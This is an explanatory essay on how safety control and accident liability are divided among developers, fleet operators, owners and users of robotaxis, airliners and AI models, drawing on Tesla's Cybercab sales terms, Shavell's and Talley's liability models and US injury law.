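# How safety responsibility shifts when AI is run by fleets instead of individual owners

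## Who controls an AI system when it is owned, rented or run in a fleet

Responsibility for a machine's safety means preventing accidents and answering for those that still happen. With a private car, both fall largely on one person, who usually owns, drives, services and insures it. A fleet is a set of vehicles, aircraft or copies of an AI model that one organisation runs at the same time, and it divides that person's work among several parties. The people who use a fleet usually don't own it and have little control over it. Airlines have worked this way for about a century, and driverless taxis and chatbots now do too.

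Consider one trip across a city on a wet evening, made in a private car.

- The maker decided, years earlier, how the car brakes and what its warning lights mean.
- The owner decides when to replace the tyres, what insurance to buy and who may borrow the keys.
- The driver decides whether to set out in the rain at all, which road to take, how fast to go and when to brake.

Now the same trip in a robotaxi, a taxi that software drives with nobody at the wheel.

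- The developer of the driving software decides how much distance the car keeps, what it treats as an obstacle and when it gives up and stops. A change to any of these can reach every car in the fleet.
- The company running the fleet decides which streets are open to the cars, how much rain is too much, how often someone cleans the sensors and how many staff watch from a control room.
- The passenger decides where to go.

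In a driverless fleet, the developer and the fleet company make the decisions a driver would otherwise make. The developer's software controls speed and braking. The fleet company decides whether to operate in the rain, and its decision covers hundreds of cars at once, whereas a cautious driver could keep only one car at home.

### The parties

The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or driving system. For physical products such as cars and aircraft, it is also the maker. The fleet operator runs many copies of a system and decides where, when and how people use them. A deployer is a business that builds another organisation's AI model into its own service, such as a bank that uses a bought-in model on its help page. The owner holds legal title to a vehicle, an aircraft or a copy of a model, and may or may not control it. The end user is the passenger, driver or person typing,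 who uses the system without running it. A third party is someone who suffers harm and has no contract with the developer, operator or user, such as a pedestrian or a person whom a chatbot defames.

One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, develops its driving system and runs cars that use it. A hobby pilot who owns a small plane also flies it and usually books the mechanic.

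People get access to AI models in three main ways, and the type of access determines much of who controls what. A cloud-hosted model runs on servers in a data centre. The end user sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never holds a copy of the model. Businesses can build a cloud-hosted model into their own products through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and receive answers. They typically pay by the amount of text that passes through. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. Anyone with adequate hardware can then download a copy, run it and alter it.

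### Five kinds of control

In most of these arrangements, no single party controls the system, because there are at least five kinds of control and a different party can hold each one.

1. Control over design is the power to decide what the system can do and how it behaves when something goes wrong.
2. Control over updates is the power to change, withhold or reverse the software after people have begun using it.
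3. Control over where and when the system may run covers streets, weather and hours for a vehicle. For a model it covers countries, customers and permitted uses.
4. Control over maintenance and staffing covers tyres, sensors, servers, and the number and training of the people who watch over the system.
5. Control over conduct in the moment is the power to brake, turn, answer or refuse as events unfold.

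The table shows who typically holds each kind in seven arrangements.

| System | Design | Updates | Where and when it may run | Maintenance and staffing | Conduct in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | Maker | Maker issues them; owner usually accepts them or books them in | Owner and driver | Owner | Driver |
| Robotaxi | Developer of the driving system; maker of the vehicle | Developer | Fleet operator, within its permit | Fleet operator or its contractors | Driving software, with remote staff in reserve |
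| Private aircraft | Maker, with a regulator's approval | Maker issues them, owner has them fitted, regulator can compel them | Owner and pilot, within airspace rules | Owner, through certified mechanics | Pilot |
| Airliner | Maker, with a regulator's approval | Maker issues them, airline fits them, regulator can compel them | Airline, under its operating licence | Airline or its contractors | Captain and crew, with air traffic control |
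| Chatbot | Developer | Developer | Developer; end user chooses when to ask | Developer and its data-centre suppliers | Model, responding to the end user's prompts |
| Business using a model through an API | Developer for the model; deployer for the service around it | Developer; deployer picks among versions still on offer | Deployer, within the developer's terms of use | Developer for the servers; deployer for its own service and staff | Model, under the deployer's instructions and the end user's prompts |
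| Open-weight model on one's own machine | Developer until release; after that, anyone who alters a copy | Person running it | Person running it | Person running it | Model, under that person's instructions |

The table omits privately owned self-driving cars because they do not fit in a single row, as the Cybercab example below shows.

The aviation rows show what fleet operation changes without automation. An airline takes over route planning, maintenance and staffing from the individual owner, but a human crew still flies the plane. Fleet operation alone therefore moves the third and fourth kinds of control, while the fifth stays with a person on board unless automation moves it too. Robotaxis make both changes at once, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from airlines to them. An airline captain faces the same danger as the passengers and can refuse to take off, but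 a robotaxi has nobody on board in that role.

Automation also shifts human decisions earlier. A driver decides to brake in the moment, but when software brakes, people made the relevant decisions weeks or months before, in the design and the latest update. Unless remote staff step in, whoever controls the design and updates has already determined most of the system's conduct. The same is true when a chatbot refuses to answer a dangerous request, though a user's wording influences a chatbot far more than a passenger's wishes influence a robotaxi's braking.

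The AI rows differ widely in who has control. The developer of an ordinary chatbot also operates the fleet and controls nearly everything. When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, the user controls nearly everything except the original design, and the developer cannot repair or withdraw the copy. That makes it the closest thing in AI to the old private car, and in some ways a clearer case of individual control, since few motorists rebuild their own engines.

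### Title without control

Owning a machine did not always mean controlling it, even long before AI. A rental company owns and services its cars, but its customers drive them. Leasing companies own a large share of the world's airliners and fly none of them. Tesla's 2026 terms for the Cybercab, a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel or pedals, reverse this arrangement by letting the maker keep control of a car it has sold.

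Under Tesla's initial sales agreements, a Cybercab buyer pays $29,990 for the car and must also pay $299 a month for a subscription (Muller, *Tesla's Cybercab*, Axios, 2026). The subscription covers autonomous driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tyres and windscreens. *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers, but it won't move* (TechSpot, 2026) puts the five-year cost at about $47,600 before taxes, charging and insurance.

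A Cybercab's subscription matters mainly because the car has no other means of driving and cannot use public roads without it. Owners of any other Tesla can cancel the $99-a-month Full Self-Driving plan and still drive by hand, as TechSpot pointed out. Tesla can raise the price on 30 days' notice, and it treats continued use of the service after a rule change as agreement to the new rules.

The other restrictions go further than most people would expect of something they had bought. In Muller's account:

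- Owners may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty for doing so is at least $50,000, well above the price of the car, and Tesla can disable the vehicle remotely.
- Owners generally may not lend the car unless they ride along, though Tesla can make exceptions through its app.
- Owners may not earn money with it from passengers or deliveries unless Tesla authorises it.
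- The car runs only in areas that Tesla has approved, and Tesla may redraw them.
- Owners must find their own insurance, even though Tesla's software does all the driving.

Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the approved areas lay within eight cities when orders opened in November, five in Texas and three in Florida. If a zone were redrawn to exclude an owner's street, the car could no longer drive home.

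The buyer has very little of the five kinds of control. Tesla designs and updates the car, sets the zone where it can drive and handles routine upkeep, and Tesla's software does the driving. The owner chooses destinations inside the zone, keeps the cabin clean and pays. As Muller noted, it is unclear who would be liable for a crash. The duty to insure does not settle the question, since a car policy also covers theft and hail, and having to buy one is not an admission of fault. But the owner will be paying premiums on a risk they can barely influence, other than by travelling less.

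Some of this concentration of control has a reasonable safety justification. When a car with no pedals gets stuck, its occupants cannot drive it out. For now, a Tesla employee drives it free remotely, according to *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026), which covered the company's shareholder meeting on December 3. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, compared this to steering a radio-controlled car and said that opening the function to everyone on the internet would be dangerous, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026). He is surely right. Tesla is writing software that would let owners free their own cars, which Musk estimated at the meeting was still a week or two from completion (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). Limiting cars to approved areas is defensible for a similar reason,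 because a developer should keep its cars away from a difficult railway crossing it has not checked. It is harder to see how safety explains a $50,000 penalty for an unauthorised resale.

Tesla's agreement for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software in its ordinary cars, holds the driver responsible for safe operation at all times. That driver has a wheel, a brake and a legal duty to use them, even if people supervise software badly. A Cybercab owner has neither a wheel nor a brake, so a similar clause would assign a duty that nobody in the car could carry out.

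These are early terms for very few cars. Musk spoke of selling "a few" in December and said most Cybercabs would stay in Tesla's hands. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) quotes a Tesla vice-president as saying that all the Cybercabs coming off the Texas line in October were going into the company's own fleet. Tesla may well loosen the contract. Musk has called the monthly fee too high, and Tesla's head of AI has suggested the second quarter of 2027 for letting customers' cars join the taxi network, according to TechSpot. Federal regulators are still examining how Tesla certified a car without manual controls as meeting national safety standards. Prices and lending rules can change with the next version of the agreement, but the owner of a car without pedals will still depend on whoever runs the software.

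### Fleets that several firms share

Several companies can share the work of operating a fleet. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that Uber handles all the fleet logistics for Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, while Waymo remains the legal operator and keeps responsibility for the driving system. In June 2026, Waymo also announced a multi-year partnership with a specialist, Element Fleet Management (Zulovich, 2026, *Element partners with Waymo to scale autonomous mobility*).

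In Uber's other big project, the carmaker Lucid builds the vehicles, the start-up Nuro supplies the self-driving technology, and Uber provides the ride service. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reports that the original plan was for at least 20,000 Lucid SUVs, and that the partners expect to reach Houston by mid-2027 after a first launch in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Responsibility for an accident can be hard to untangle when a fleet's work is split among firms in this way. For example, a depot crew might send out a car with a dirty sensor. The driving software should detect the dirt and keep the car in the depot, but its threshold is slightly too lenient. The ride service, short of cars, sends it to a busy street anyway. Each firm could have prevented the resulting collision, and each can point to another that could have done so more easily. A private owner who skipped the cleaning,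 ignored the dirt and drove anyway would be responsible for all three failures. Splitting a fleet can bring in expertise, since a depot company may clean sensors better than a software company would, but it also creates handovers that someone must be responsible for.

Cloud-hosted AI has the same layered structure. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models from its own data centres. A bank that uses one of these models in a help page adds its own instructions and customer records. If the help page gives a customer harmful advice, the fault might lie in the model, the instructions or the records, even though the customer saw only the bank's branding.

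### Owners who lend their cars to a platform

In another mixed form, private owners would hand their self-driving cars to a taxi platform whenever they do not need them. Tesla has promised this for years, but it hardly exists yet. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026), a November paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models how such a market might settle.

In the model, each person needs a car for a fraction ξ of the time. An owner can list the car on the platform for a fraction s of the time, where s is at most 1 − ξ. Riders pay a price p per unit of use, the platform keeps a commission γ, and the owner receives (1 − γ)p. To show how long private cars sit idle, the paper cites the average of 58.6 minutes a day that Americans spend travelling by vehicle. For an owner who needs a car for exactly that long, ξ is about 0.04, so they could list the car for up to 96% of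 the time. If the commission were 25%, for example, the owner would receive 75 cents of each dollar in fares.

Some people buy a car partly for the rental income, and some would buy one only to rent it out. Others decide not to own a car when shared ones are cheap and plentiful. Using American travel and cost data, Li and Zardini found that sharing can raise or lower ownership, depending on market density, car costs and how the platform runs. Self-driving cars therefore won't necessarily end private ownership, and thousands of residents could own the cars in a city's large robotaxi fleet.

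Those residents would not be running it. While a car is on the platform, the platform matches it to riders and manages its return when the owner calls it back, and the owner has no say over when trips happen. The paper treats this as a drawback for the owner, whose car may be across town when it is time to leave for work. It models prices, waiting times and ownership costs, but not accidents. The loss of control also affects safety, because an owner who lists a car for the afternoon chooses to expose it to more traffic, and therefore more risk, without deciding which roads it takes or whether it should stop in bad weather.

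### Whether duties should follow control

All this suggests, as a working claim, that safety duties should depend more on who controls a system than on who owns it. A duty to prevent accidents achieves little if it falls on someone who has no means of preventing them. The buyer of a Cybercab cannot repair its braking software, but Tesla can. An airline, rather than the leasing company that owns the plane, decides whether the crew has had enough sleep to fly.

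There are serious objections to assigning duties by control rather than ownership. An injured cyclist can trace a number plate to an owner in minutes, whereas working out who controlled what may require contracts, software logs and a lawsuit. Control also comes in degrees, so a rule that assigns duties to "whoever had control" could leave three companies arguing while the cyclist waits for compensation. A company might even give up a useful power, such as the ability to stop its cars remotely, to escape the duty attached to it. Owners also decide how much a system is used, which the five kinds of control partly miss. Someone who buys a second Cybercab to put on a taxi network has added risk to the streets, however little control that person has over the driving.

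The objection about tracing owners seems the weakest, because the law could let the injured person claim from one easily identified party and leave the companies to divide the bill among themselves. The worry about companies shedding control is harder to answer, and suggests that a company's duties should sometimes depend on the control it could reasonably have kept as well as the control it has. The claim would be much weaker if the parties with the most control responded to the duty by hiding incidents or reducing safety margins when individual owners would not have.

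## How liability for accidents affects spending on safety

A company that controls a danger may still do little about it if other people bear the cost of the accidents. Liability makes the company pay, and economists have a standard model of how this threat affects spending on safety. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) sets out the model in full, with numerical examples. The model assumes that people weigh costs against probabilities. This is a fair description of a fleet operator with actuaries on its staff, but it overstates how carefully most drivers calculate.

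### When only one side can prevent the accident

Victims cannot prevent some accidents, such as an aircraft hitting a building. The party that causes such an accident, whom economists call the injurer, spends an amount x on care, meaning anything costly that makes an accident less likely or less severe. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending on care rises. If an accident does harm h, the expected harm is p(x)h. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care minimizes their sum, x + p(x)h.

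In Shavell's example, an accident causes harm of 100. The last three columns show what the injurer can expect to pay under each legal rule.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Society's total cost | Injurer's cost, no liability | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
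| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care would prevent more accidents, but the extra 3 spent on it would save only 2 in harm.

With no liability, injurers pay only for care, so they take none. Under strict liability, they pay for both care and all the harm they cause. Their costs then equal the total cost to society, so they choose moderate care. Under negligence, they pay for harm only if they took less care than the court requires. If the court requires moderate care, an injurer can avoid an expected liability of 15 by spending 3 on care.

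Strict liability and negligence produce the same care here, but courts need to know much more to apply negligence. Besides the size of the harm, which is all they need under strict liability, they must work out how much care the injurer took and how much would have been worthwhile. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss.

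Courts miss some precautions when judging negligence. They can rarely find out how often a driver checked the mirror, so the threat of a negligence claim does little to make drivers check it. A strictly liable driver saves money by taking any precaution that prevents accidents, whether or not a court would have considered it.

### When both sides can prevent it

A driver can reduce the risk of an accident by slowing down, and a cyclist can reduce it by using lights. In Shavell's two-sided example, the driver's care costs 3 and the cyclist's costs 2. If neither takes care, the expected harm is 15. The total cost, meaning the cost of care plus the expected harm, is 14 if only the cyclist takes care, 13 if only the driver does, and 11 if both do.

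Plain strict liability no longer gives the best result. The driver takes care, but the cyclist expects full compensation and has no financial reason to do the same, so the total stays at 13. The example fits damage to a bicycle better than bodily injury, which people try to avoid even if someone else pays. A negligence rule lowers the total to 11. The driver takes due care to avoid liability, so the cyclist bears any remaining loss and spends 2 to cut the expected loss from 10 to 6.

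Strict liability also reaches 11 when combined with a defence of contributory negligence, which bars careless victims from recovering damages. Comparative negligence, which splits the loss between two careless parties, reaches 11 as well.

For a fleet, the right version of the model depends on who gets hurt. Robotaxi passengers can do little to protect themselves beyond wearing a seat belt, so their injuries are close to the one-sided case. Pedestrians and other drivers can do much more to avoid being hurt.

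### Care and activity level

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes care from activity level. For a driver, care means things like taking bends slowly, and activity level is the number of miles driven. Suppose each trip costs the driver 3 in care and still leaves other people with an expected harm of 10. Counting that harm, a trip is worth making only if the driver gets more than 13 out of it.

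In Shavell's example, a driver's first trip is worth 40, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. Two trips are socially optimal, and a strictly liable driver makes two. Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't pay for the harm, so the driver also makes the third trip, which is worth 9 and requires only 3 in spending on care. More generally, the driver should add trips until the benefit of one more equals x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care per trip and p(x)h is the expected harm. Under negligence, the driver continues until that benefit equals x.

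Companies pass the same error on to their customers through prices. Shavell imagines a product that costs 10 to make, plus 2 for care, and still causes strangers an expected harm of 3. Competition pushes the price to 12 under negligence and to 15 under strict liability. Someone who values the product at 13 will buy it at 12, although it costs society 15.

Courts never find a firm negligent for producing too much, since they would have to judge what every trip or product was worth. Fleets make part of that judgment easier because operators log every mile and cloud providers count every request, but these records don't show whether the benefit justified the risk. The problem also grows with the fleet. If an operator expanded from 400 cars to 4,000 and every car drove carefully, the victims would bear the cost of the extra accidents under negligence.

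American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls the "uncommon" requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity. Driving is an obvious candidate for strict liability, and Germany and France already applied it to cars that hit pedestrians when Shavell compared the countries in 2002.

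### Injurers who cannot pay

Liability is less effective against a judgment-proof party, one too poor to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, considers this a substantial problem because people and firms often cause harm that costs far more than their assets are worth.

The table above shows why. Suppose the injurer has only 50 to lose, half the harm an accident would do. Taking no care means a 15% chance of losing 50, an expected cost of 7.5. Moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10% chance of losing 50, for a total expected cost of 8. A strictly liable injurer therefore takes no care. Moderate care would be cheaper only if the injurer had more than 60 to lose. Under a negligence rule, the injurer still takes moderate care, because it costs 3 and removes the liability altogether, while taking no care has an expected cost of 7.5. The injurer would take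 no care under negligence only with less than 20 to lose.

Poor injurers also do too much of the risky activity, since they don't pay the full cost of the accidents they cause. Shavell's remedies include minimum assets for anyone entering the business, safety regulation, criminal penalties and vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer liable for the injurer's accidents. A large fleet operator can usually pay more than a private motorist, but it could put each city's cars into a separate company with few assets.

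Insurance may increase or reduce spending on safety, depending on whether the insurer can see how much care the customer takes. If it can, it will charge a premium equal to the expected harm, so the customer saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If it cannot, it faces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Economists have also studied this tendency among drivers who lease their taxis. Insurers facing moral hazard typically sell only partial cover, so that the customer still bears some of the loss. Detailed fleet logs should make it easier for insurers to see how much care an operator takes.

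### What one fix is worth

Suppose engineers find a flaw in a car's driving software. Fixing it costs $50,000 however many cars receive the fix, and it cuts each car's yearly chance of a $2 million accident by 1 in 100,000. The fix is worth $20 a year for a single car ($2 million divided by 100,000), so no owner of one car would pay $50,000 for it. An operator with 4,000 cars gains $80,000 a year and recovers the cost in seven and a half months. Any fleet of more than 2,500 cars would recover it within a year.

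The same calculation applies to a cloud-hosted AI model, where one correction can reach every user. Someone running a single copy of an open-weight model is in the same position as someone who owns one car.

The fleet's advantage comes from spreading a fixed cost over many cars, so it disappears when the cost rises with each car. If a yearly inspection costs $30 per car and prevents $20 of expected harm per car, it isn't worth the money whether the owner has one car or 4,000.

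Comparing a fleet with a single owner also makes fleets look better than they are. A carmaker with 4,000 customers could do the software work for $12.50 a car, and would do it if customers were willing to pay or if the law made the maker liable for crashes. Private ownership is at a real disadvantage when the maker isn't liable and customers won't pay, perhaps because they can't tell that the repaired software is safer.

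Even the fleet operator would be acting on an estimate. Across 4,000 cars, the fix prevents 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years on average, so a manager might not see the benefit during their career.

The $80,000 figure assumes that the operator would bear the whole $2 million. Often it would not.

| Situation | Average loss the operator counts per accident | Yearly value of the fix to the operator |
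|---|---|---|
| Operator bears the full loss | $2 million | $80,000 |
| Half the loss falls on people who cannot recover it | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Operator has only $1 million to lose | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Victims trace only half of these accidents to the software | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Operator is liable for 75% of the loss, and victims trace 80% of the accidents | $1.2 million | $48,000 |

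Only an operator that bears the full loss would recover the $50,000 within a year. The bottom row is perhaps the most worrying, because two fairly modest gaps make the fix unprofitable in that year. But if the fix lasted five years, an operator bearing only an eighth of the loss would break even, ignoring interest.

Shavell proposes raising damages when victims often fail to trace the cause of an accident. If victims trace the cause of a harm h with probability q, damages of h/q bring the expected payment back to h. When they trace half the accidents, the operator would pay $4 million for each $2 million accident they can prove. The remedy works only if the operator has $4 million to lose, so raising damages to make up for untraced accidents can leave the operator judgment-proof.

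### When moving liability only changes prices

When several firms share the running of a fleet, lawmakers must decide which of them pays for accidents. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. Suppose a developer licenses driving software for $10,000 a car each year, and crashes cost another $1,000 a car. An operator that pays for the crashes spends $11,000 a car. If the law makes the developer pay instead, the developer raises its fee to $11,000, and the operator's total is unchanged. Even when the operator pays for crashes, the developer has an incentive to improve the software, because the operator will pay more for software that has fewer crashes.

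Shavell reaches the same result for customers who know the risks perfectly. A product made without care sells for 10 and has an expected harm to the buyer of 9, so an informed buyer treats its price as 19. A rival's product made with care sells for 12 and has an expected harm of 3, for a total of 15, so the careless firm loses its customers even if no one sues it.

This reasoning depends on the contracting parties bearing the whole loss between them. A pedestrian has no contract with either firm. If an injured pedestrian cannot claim compensation from anyone, both firms save money by ignoring the injury when they negotiate. Once the law makes at least one firm pay, the injury affects the price they agree on, and it matters less which firm is liable.

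The argument also fails when buyers cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, because a firm that spends more on safety then cannot charge more for it and has no reason to spend. Shavell expects commercial buyers to know more than consumers do, since they buy often and in large quantities. An operator with thousands of cars can test the software it licenses in ways that a Cybercab buyer cannot, although it may struggle to judge future updates.

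If the law lets a contract decide which firm is liable to victims, contracts will tend to place liability with the firm least able to pay. Suppose an operator with $1 million in assets agrees to take on liability for $2 million accidents that a wealthy developer would otherwise have paid for. The operator would become insolvent after paying half the damages, so the two firms have halved their combined expected bill and can share the saving. Letting victims claim the full amount from either firm would remove the gain.

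### Collisions between driverless cars

Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that the usual liability rules work poorly when two driverless cars collide. Suppose each owner loses $25,000, so that society loses $50,000. With no liability, each owner bears $25,000. Under strict liability, the owners pay each other $25,000, so each still bears a net loss of $25,000.

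Making the carmakers strictly liable changes nothing in the model. Each maker pays for the damage its car does to the other car and recovers the money through a per-mile charge to its own customer. The customer pays $25,000 per accident through that charge and nothing for damage to their own car, which the other maker covers.

Owners who bear only half the loss from accidents spend too little on safety and travel too much. In one of Shavell's illustrations, spending an extra $1,000 on a safer car prevents 0.025 accidents. This saves society $1,250, but the owner saves only $625, which is less than the extra price, so the owner buys the cheaper car. Another 1,000 miles of travel adds $750 in expected accident losses, of which the owner bears $375.

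In the model, making carmakers liable only for unsafe cars would produce safe cars but still leave too much travel. Courts would also have to decide whether a sensor should detect black ice, for example, or how long a maker should test a new material.

Shavell's remedy is strict liability with damages paid to the state. Each owner, or each maker, pays the state for the damage to the other car, and nobody receives compensation. An owner then bears $25,000 for their own car and $25,000 for the other car, which is the full social cost. The two sides together bear $100,000 for a $50,000 accident because they are strangers who choose their cars and mileage separately, and each choice should reflect the whole loss.

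The most obvious objection is that victims get nothing. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves, and that insurance compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do. The claim about cost is hard to dispute, since his 2008 article cites estimates that administering the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. But insurance does not help people who cannot afford it.

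The rule also gives people a reason to hide collisions, because two parties who hide one save $50,000 between them. Shavell relies on electronic records to expose hidden collisions, but in a fleet the operator may well be the one keeping those records.

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, object that roads are unlikely to have only driverless cars soon, and may never do so because there are so many pedestrians and cyclists. Shavell answers that the rule could in principle cover any mixture of road users. He is less sure that it would be worth adopting for accidents in which one side does the harm and the other suffers it, because ordinary strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work fairly well there.

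Shavell leaves vehicle rental out of his model and accepts that his rule would cause overspending on safety if both parties made their decisions together. A fleet operator that owns both cars makes both decisions. If it is also liable for its passengers' injuries, it already bears the full $50,000, and paying the state another $50,000 would double its cost. The state could avoid this by charging operators only for damage outside their own fleets.

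Any special rule also becomes less necessary as one fleet grows, which is one of the few safety arguments for a monopoly. If half of an operator's collisions are between its own cars, it bears an average of $37,500 out of every $50,000 even without Shavell's rule.

### Roads shared with human drivers

*Automatorts* (Talley 2019), a preliminary draft, models mixed traffic. Driving software's precautions are set in advance, so in the model its designers choose how much to spend on making it handle a larger share of possible situations. The model assumes that the software avoids every accident in the situations it can handle, and that in all others safety depends entirely on the pedestrian.

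If victims bear their own losses, vehicle designers have no financial reason to spend on safety. Under pure strict liability, pedestrians take no care and designers overspend on safety to make up for it. Talley finds that a negligence rule can work if courts judge the design rather than the driving. Strict liability with a contributory negligence defence can also work.

Under either rule, damages may need to exceed the actual harm, because a developer that considers only crash damages ignores the effort people make to protect themselves from its cars. Talley's correction adds to damages the cost of that effort divided by the chance of a crash. If crossing carefully took $1 worth of a pedestrian's time and still left a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, damages would rise by $100,000 per crash.

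Di and colleagues drop the all-or-nothing assumption about software. In their game, a lawmaker sets standards of care, a carmaker then chooses the quality of its sensors, and human drivers respond. The drivers take less care around driverless cars than around each other. This is moral hazard again, since the car's cautious driving protects them from their own carelessness. In the main simulation, total crashes still fall as driverless cars spread.

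Other settings give worse results. When the carmaker cares much more about the cost of sensors than about crashes, driverless cars make the roads more dangerous until they reach about 40% of traffic. Separate lanes for driverless cars lead to more crashes than mixed lanes until driverless cars reach about 60% of traffic, because a carmaker that no longer worries about human drivers buys worse sensors.

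These percentages come from formulas whose parameters the researchers chose partly so that the game would have a single solution, so they are not forecasts. The comparison with real crashes is also rough. It uses a human crash rate of 0.08, but the underlying figures, 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, give about 0.008. The finding that people take less care around cautious machines is easier to believe than any of the thresholds.

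The two models differ on how careful people should have to be. Talley would often hold pedestrians and drivers to a higher standard around driverless cars. In the simulations by Di and colleagues, the best standard for human drivers falls as driverless cars become more common, and it drops below the standard for driverless cars once they make up more than half of traffic.

The disagreement is about how software fails. People around a car must be ready to do everything if it becomes useless in an unfamiliar situation, but better sensors can replace some of their attention if it only gets a little worse. The software probably fails differently on black ice than it does around a badly parked van.

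Neither model includes a separate fleet operator, who can change the risk without changing the software. For example, an operator can keep the cars off unlit rural roads, which raises the share of situations they can handle and requires no engineering. But the operator loses fares by doing this, and has little reason to accept that loss if only the developer is liable, unless the developer's fee depends on where the cars go.

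## Who pays when a driverless car or an aircraft crashes

Economic models of liability start with a rule about who pays, but an injured person with a hospital bill has to find someone who owes them money under laws written mostly for human drivers.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing in an American city. She breaks her pelvis, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $400,000. Her legal claim depends on who or what was driving. The table compares three cases, though details differ between states.

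| | Private car with a human driver | Robotaxi run by its developer | Private car that drives itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she sues | Driver, and in some states the owner | The company, and perhaps the vehicle's maker | Maker, and the owner if the owner neglected the car |
| What she must prove | The driver took less than reasonable care | The company was careless, or the driving system had a defect | A defect, or careless upkeep |
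| Who insures | Owner's motor insurer | Company's commercial insurer, or the company itself | Owner's motor insurer and the maker's product insurer |
| Who can recover the money afterwards | Driver's insurer, from anyone else at fault | Company, from its suppliers and contractors | Owner's insurer, from the maker, unless a contract prevents it |

### A human driver

Against a human driver, she has to prove negligence. If the driver ran a red light in front of witnesses, that is easy.

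Collecting the money is harder. California, for example, requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of liability cover for each person they injure. Abraham and Rabin (2019) note in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* that victims almost never pursue a driver's personal assets, and that about one driver in eight had no liability insurance. A pedestrian hit by a driver with minimum cover might collect $30,000 of her $400,000 and have to seek the rest from her own insurance.

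Liability also does little to make drivers more careful. They mostly feel it as a higher insurance premium some time later, which Abraham and Rabin consider a very weak incentive. Fear of killing someone or dying probably affects how people drive more than liability does.

The victim may also be able to recover damages from someone other than the driver through vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's negligence without being at fault itself. This usually applies to employers. If the driver was an employee delivering parcels, the delivery company owes the damages too, which gives it a reason to hire careful drivers and set schedules they can keep. Some states, including New York and Florida, also make car owners liable for the negligence of people who borrow their cars. In all these cases, a person must have been negligent before another party can be held vicariously liable.

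### A robotaxi run by its developer

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can't sue its software, so they sue the company. DK Law, an injury firm advertising for clients with claims against Waymo, describes two grounds for suing in California, negligence and product liability.

Negligence applies easily to decisions that people at the company made, such as sending out a car with a dirty sensor, but it is less clear how it applies to the software's braking. A court could ask whether a careful human driver would have stopped in time or whether competent engineers would have built software that did, and the first question costs much less to litigate.

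Product liability makes a maker pay for harm caused by a defect. American law recognizes three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one badly wired sensor. A design defect is present in every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, however careful they were. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost, which raises many of the same questions as a negligence claim. The pedestrian would need engineers to examine the software, and most of the evidence would be on the company's servers.

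A bystander hit by a company's driverless car has advantages over someone hit by a private motorist. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before putting driverless cars on its roads. The company's rider terms also don't bind the bystander, who never accepted them. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, settled with a pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Changing Lanes. A human driver had hit that pedestrian first and fled, so Cruise was the party she could find.

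After paying, the company can try to recover the money from a sensor supplier or a cleaning contractor under their contracts, but it can't pass on losses caused by its own software errors or decision to operate in a storm. For accidents that victims can prove, the company has a strong incentive to take care because it bears the loss and controls nearly everything that could have prevented it.

### A private car that drives itself

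The third case depends on how much of the driving the car does, which engineers rank by level. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a person watches the road. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions it was built for.

TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) stresses that those owners are still legally in control, because the system is Level 2. The pedestrian would sue such an owner as she would any other driver. She could add a defect claim against Tesla, as the plaintiffs did in Benavides v. Tesla, where the jury assigned the company a third of the fault.

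The occupant of a Level 4 car may have been asleep and blameless. The owner is liable for their own neglect, such as ignoring a repair notice, but laws that make owners pay for a borrower's negligence don't obviously apply when nobody borrowed or drove the car. That leaves the injured person to claim against the maker, which requires proving a defect. She could end up worse off than in either of the other cases, because the owner's insurer could say its customer did nothing wrong and the maker could say its software worked as designed.

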